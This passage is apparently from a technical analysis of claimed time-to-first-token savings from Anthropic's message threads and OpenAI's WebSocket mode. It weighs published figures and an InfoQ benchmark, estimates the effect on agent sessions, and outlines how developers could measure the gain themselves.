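The biggest assumption behind the 35% figure is that nothing else changed. OpenAI once cut TTFT by almost half through work on its own servers, without changing what clients sent. If Anthropic compared October with November, any similar work in between would count toward the 35%. Comparing randomly chosen users with and without threads over the same days would avoid this problem, and Anthropic may well have such data, since companies often introduce features that way. A comparison with users who simply don't have threads would be less reliable, because that group includes people who use Claude Code through Amazon Bedrock, where Amazon's systems handle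 the requests.

A thread might also save time by stopping a client from accidentally invalidating its own prompt cache. Some of the 35% would then come from avoided prefill. A few such requests would barely change the median, so this matters only if accidental invalidation was common.

Medians can also mislead. Suppose 50 requests take 1.3 seconds and 51 take 2 seconds, so the median is 2 seconds. If one of the slow requests speeds up to 1.3 seconds, the median falls 35%, to 1.3 seconds, although the other 100 requests take as long as before. Real waits are more spread out than this, but a 35% drop in the median doesn't mean the typical request got 35% faster.

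On the other hand, continue requests probably save more than 35% if Anthropic's figure also counts the full uploads that start or restart a thread.

Whether the 35% includes upload time depends on when timing started. Under the definition in Anthropic's glossary, it doesn't, so someone on a slow connection would save more than the figure suggests. If Claude Code timed the requests on users' machines, the figure already includes the upload.

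Most of the requests probably had a cached history. On Claude Sonnet 5, Epoch AI's results imply a wait of about 7 seconds for an uncached prompt of 500,000 tokens, and 35% of that is 2.4 seconds. A text prompt of that length is about 1.75 MB, so uploading it would take 2.4 seconds only on a slow connection of about 6 megabits per second. With a cached history the whole wait is much shorter, so a saving of a few tenths of a second could be 35% of it. This makes the inference plausible for long, cached conversations but doesn't confirm it.

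### An estimate for shorter requests

Anthropic says threads can help more as an agent carries more context. The 35% figure is enough to estimate roughly how much less they help in shorter conversations, even without times in seconds.

Assume that the typical request in Anthropic's sample had 750,000 tokens, that the time saved is proportional to the length of the conversation, and that the rest of the wait doesn't depend on length. The last assumption is roughly right if the history is cached. Call the wait at 750,000 tokens 1, so that a thread saves 0.35 and leaves 0.65. For a conversation of L tokens, the saving is

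s = 0.35 × L / 750,000

and the wait falls by s / (0.65 + s):

| Conversation | Estimated reduction in TTFT |
|---|---|
| 100,000 tokens | 7% |
| 250,000 tokens | 15% |
| 500,000 tokens | 26% |
| 750,000 tokens | 35% |
| 1,000,000 tokens | 42% |

The typical request may have been shorter than 750,000 tokens, since some sessions that pass 500,000 never come close to a million. If it was 600,000, the estimate for a 100,000-token conversation rises from 7% to 8%.

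In the earlier example of a 200-turn agent, the conversation grows from 20,000 to 418,000 tokens, so none of its requests reach the range Anthropic measured. On the same assumptions, a thread would cut the agent's total wait for first tokens by about 14%.

### OpenAI's 45% and 40%

OpenAI has published two figures for its own API that are easy to confuse.

Yu and Nathan report an improvement of close to 45% in time to first token (TTFT) from work that began around November 2025. OpenAI cached tokens and model settings, had its servers contact fewer intermediate services, and ran some safety classifiers faster. These changes came before WebSocket mode.

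According to OpenAI's guide, whole agent runs with 20 or more tool calls finished up to roughly 40% faster in WebSocket mode. That figure describes the best results, so the average gain must be smaller.

Yu and Nathan don't make it entirely clear what produced the 40% gain. They first present it as the result of all the improvements together, including the earlier ones, but later write that early users of WebSocket mode reported improvements of up to 40%. If the earlier work contributed, WebSocket mode alone produced a smaller gain.

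The 40% is also harder to achieve than the 45%, because a run includes the time the model spends writing and the client spends running tools. A thread that only cuts TTFT by 35% couldn't match the 40%, because even if an agent did nothing except wait for first tokens, its runs would take only 35% less time.

Other companies have reported similar gains from WebSocket mode. The team behind Cline, a coding agent, compared it with their usual HTTP connection, using GPT-5.2-codex. *Stateful Continuation for AI Agents*, a 2026 article on the software news site InfoQ, reports that Cline was about 15% faster on simple tasks and 39% faster on complex ones involving several files, with gains of 50% in the best cases. Opening the connection slightly delayed the first turn, but in long tasks the time saved on later turns soon made up for the delay.

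InfoQ's *OpenAI Introduces Websocket-Based Execution Mode to Reduce Latency in Agentic Workflows* also reports gains of up to 40% at Vercel and up to 30% at Cursor, which makes a code editor. Both companies were testing the feature in their own products, and the "up to" figures are again the best results. The article warrants some caution because it gives OpenAI's speed as about 1,000 "transactions per second", when Yu and Nathan meant tokens.

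### The InfoQ benchmark

InfoQ's article on stateful continuation also includes its own benchmark of three coding tasks: fixing a failing test, adding a search feature, and refactoring a program's API layer. The model chose which tools to call and when to stop, but the tools were simulated, so requests for a file or a test run returned prepared text.

InfoQ compared HTTP requests that resent the full conversation with WebSocket requests that carried only new input. It ran each configuration three times, with GPT-5.4 and with the smaller GPT-4o-mini. Tasks took about 8 to 11 turns on average. These were the results for GPT-5.4:

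| Average | HTTP | WebSocket | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data sent per task | 176 KB | 32 KB | −82% |
| Data received per task | 485 KB | 343 KB | −29% |
| TTFT, first turn | 1,255 ms | 1,075 ms | −14% |
| TTFT, all turns | 1,253 ms | 1,111 ms | −11% |
| Time per task | 40.8 s | 28.9 s | −29% |

With GPT-4o-mini, the client sent 86% less data and tasks took 15% less time.

The reduction in data sent is credible because it follows directly from the design. InfoQ also attributes the shorter task times to the smaller uploads, and possibly to faster processing on the server, but its own numbers don't support this.

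Either of those savings should appear in TTFT, which fell by 142 milliseconds per turn. Over 8 to 11 turns, that saves 1.1 to 1.6 seconds, but the tasks became 11.9 seconds shorter, so more than ten seconds remain unexplained. In the HTTP runs, waiting for first tokens took only 10 to 14 seconds per task in total, so the WebSocket would have had to eliminate nearly all of that waiting for TTFT to account for the whole reduction.

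The smaller upload accounts for even less of the gain. Sending 144 KB less saves about 0.06 seconds on a 20 megabit-per-second connection. It would save 11.9 seconds only on a connection as slow as 0.1 megabits per second.

More likely, the model happened to write less in the WebSocket runs. The client received 29% less data and the runs took 29% less time, so both configurations took about 84 milliseconds per kilobyte received. A WebSocket gives the model no obvious reason to write less, but a model can solve the same task in a few steps on one run and many on the next. InfoQ notes that the number of turns varied between the configurations. With so few runs, two or three unusually long ones could produce a gap of this size.

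The match doesn't prove this, because HTTP and WebSocket may wrap the same answer in different amounts of extra data. Work done after each answer, such as billing, could also slow a run without affecting TTFT, but it would have to take about a second per turn. InfoQ could settle the question by comparing how many tokens the model produced in each configuration.

The WebSocket's TTFT was 180 milliseconds shorter on the first turn, even though there is no history to leave out at that point. This was more than its average lead over all turns. InfoQ treats the first-turn difference as noise. But over HTTP, the first turn's TTFT was almost exactly the same as the average, although requests grew from 2 KB to 38 KB during a typical task. Resending the history therefore caused no visible delay in this test.

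That result isn't surprising for requests this small. A 38 KB request is about 11,000 tokens, and the shortest requests in Anthropic's sample were about 45 times as long. The benchmark is weak evidence that avoiding repeated uploads speeds up short tasks, and it can't show what happens in very long ones.

A smaller test, openai-oxide's *Benchmarks*, compares WebSocket mode with HTTP in a client library for OpenAI's API, using GPT-5.4. WebSocket mode cut the time for two successive requests from 2,362 to 1,425 milliseconds (40%). It also cut the time for a single plain-text request from 1,011 to 710 milliseconds (29%). A single request has no history to resend, so some of the gain must come from something other than a shorter upload. Message threads use ordinary HTTP requests and may not share that part of the gain.

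The result also depends heavily on the HTTP client. Another library in the same comparison, genai, completed the two requests in 1,641 milliseconds over HTTP. WebSocket mode saves only 13% of that time.

### What a 35% cut means for a whole session

If an agent spends a share f of a session waiting for first tokens and a thread cuts that wait by r, the whole session gets shorter by f × r. For each hour of an agent's work:

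| Share of time spent on TTFT | If TTFT falls by 35% | If TTFT falls by 14%, as estimated for the 200-turn agent |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.5%, or 2.1 minutes | 1.4%, or 0.8 minutes |
| 30% | 10.5%, or 6.3 minutes | 4.2%, or 2.5 minutes |
| 60% | 21%, or 12.6 minutes | 8.4%, or 5 minutes |

The 35% column assumes that every request has at least 500,000 tokens. A new session usually starts far below that, so its average saving will be smaller.

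A TTFT share of around 10% is probably more realistic than 30% or 60%. In *TraceLab*'s recorded coding sessions, tools took 59.8% of the time that users waited for the agent, and the model took 41.0%. (These add up to more than 100%, probably because some of the work overlapped.) The model's share includes the time it spent writing its reasoning and answers. Even if all of that share had been TTFT, a 35% cut in TTFT would have shortened the wait by only 14%. For TTFT to reach 30% of the total wait, it would have to take up almost three quarters of the model's time.

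In InfoQ's HTTP runs, time to first token (TTFT) took up between a quarter and a third of the task, but the tools were simulated and did no real work. For TTFT to take up 60%, the tools would have to be quick and the answers very short, or the model would have to process the history again at each turn. If the model has to reprocess the history, a thread is unlikely to achieve a 35% gain, because it doesn't shorten prefill.

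The effect almost disappears if the user's pauses count as part of the session. In *TraceLab*, these pauses made up 92.3% of all session time and the model's work only 3.3%, so a 35% cut in TTFT could save little more than 1%. Many of the pauses must have been long breaks. Counting at most one hour of each pause raises the model's share to 14.5% and the largest possible saving to about 5%. For someone watching the agent work, though, response time matters more than session length.

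### Independent tests

No independent speed test of message threads appears to have been published by early December 2026. Cornelißen repeats Anthropic's 35% figure, and Digital Matters advises developers to measure their own traffic.

A developer can measure the speed gain without repeating the main problem in InfoQ's benchmark. At several points in a long conversation, the client could send the same new message both as a continue request and as an ordinary full request, asking for a one-word answer each time. It should vary which goes first, start the timer before the upload, and check the `usage` field to confirm that both requests read the same amount from the cache.

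The test needs many repetitions. Epoch AI's timings for prompts of the same length typically varied by about 0.3 seconds on Sonnet 5 and 1.5 seconds on Opus 5, so three runs on Opus 5 would be very unlikely to reveal a saving of 0.2 seconds.

Repeating the test on a bad connection would also be useful. InfoQ's article begins with its author trying to use Claude Code over a plane's internet. By the third or fourth turn, requests were timing out because each one resent a conversation that had grown to hundreds of kilobytes. With a thread, the later requests might have gone through.
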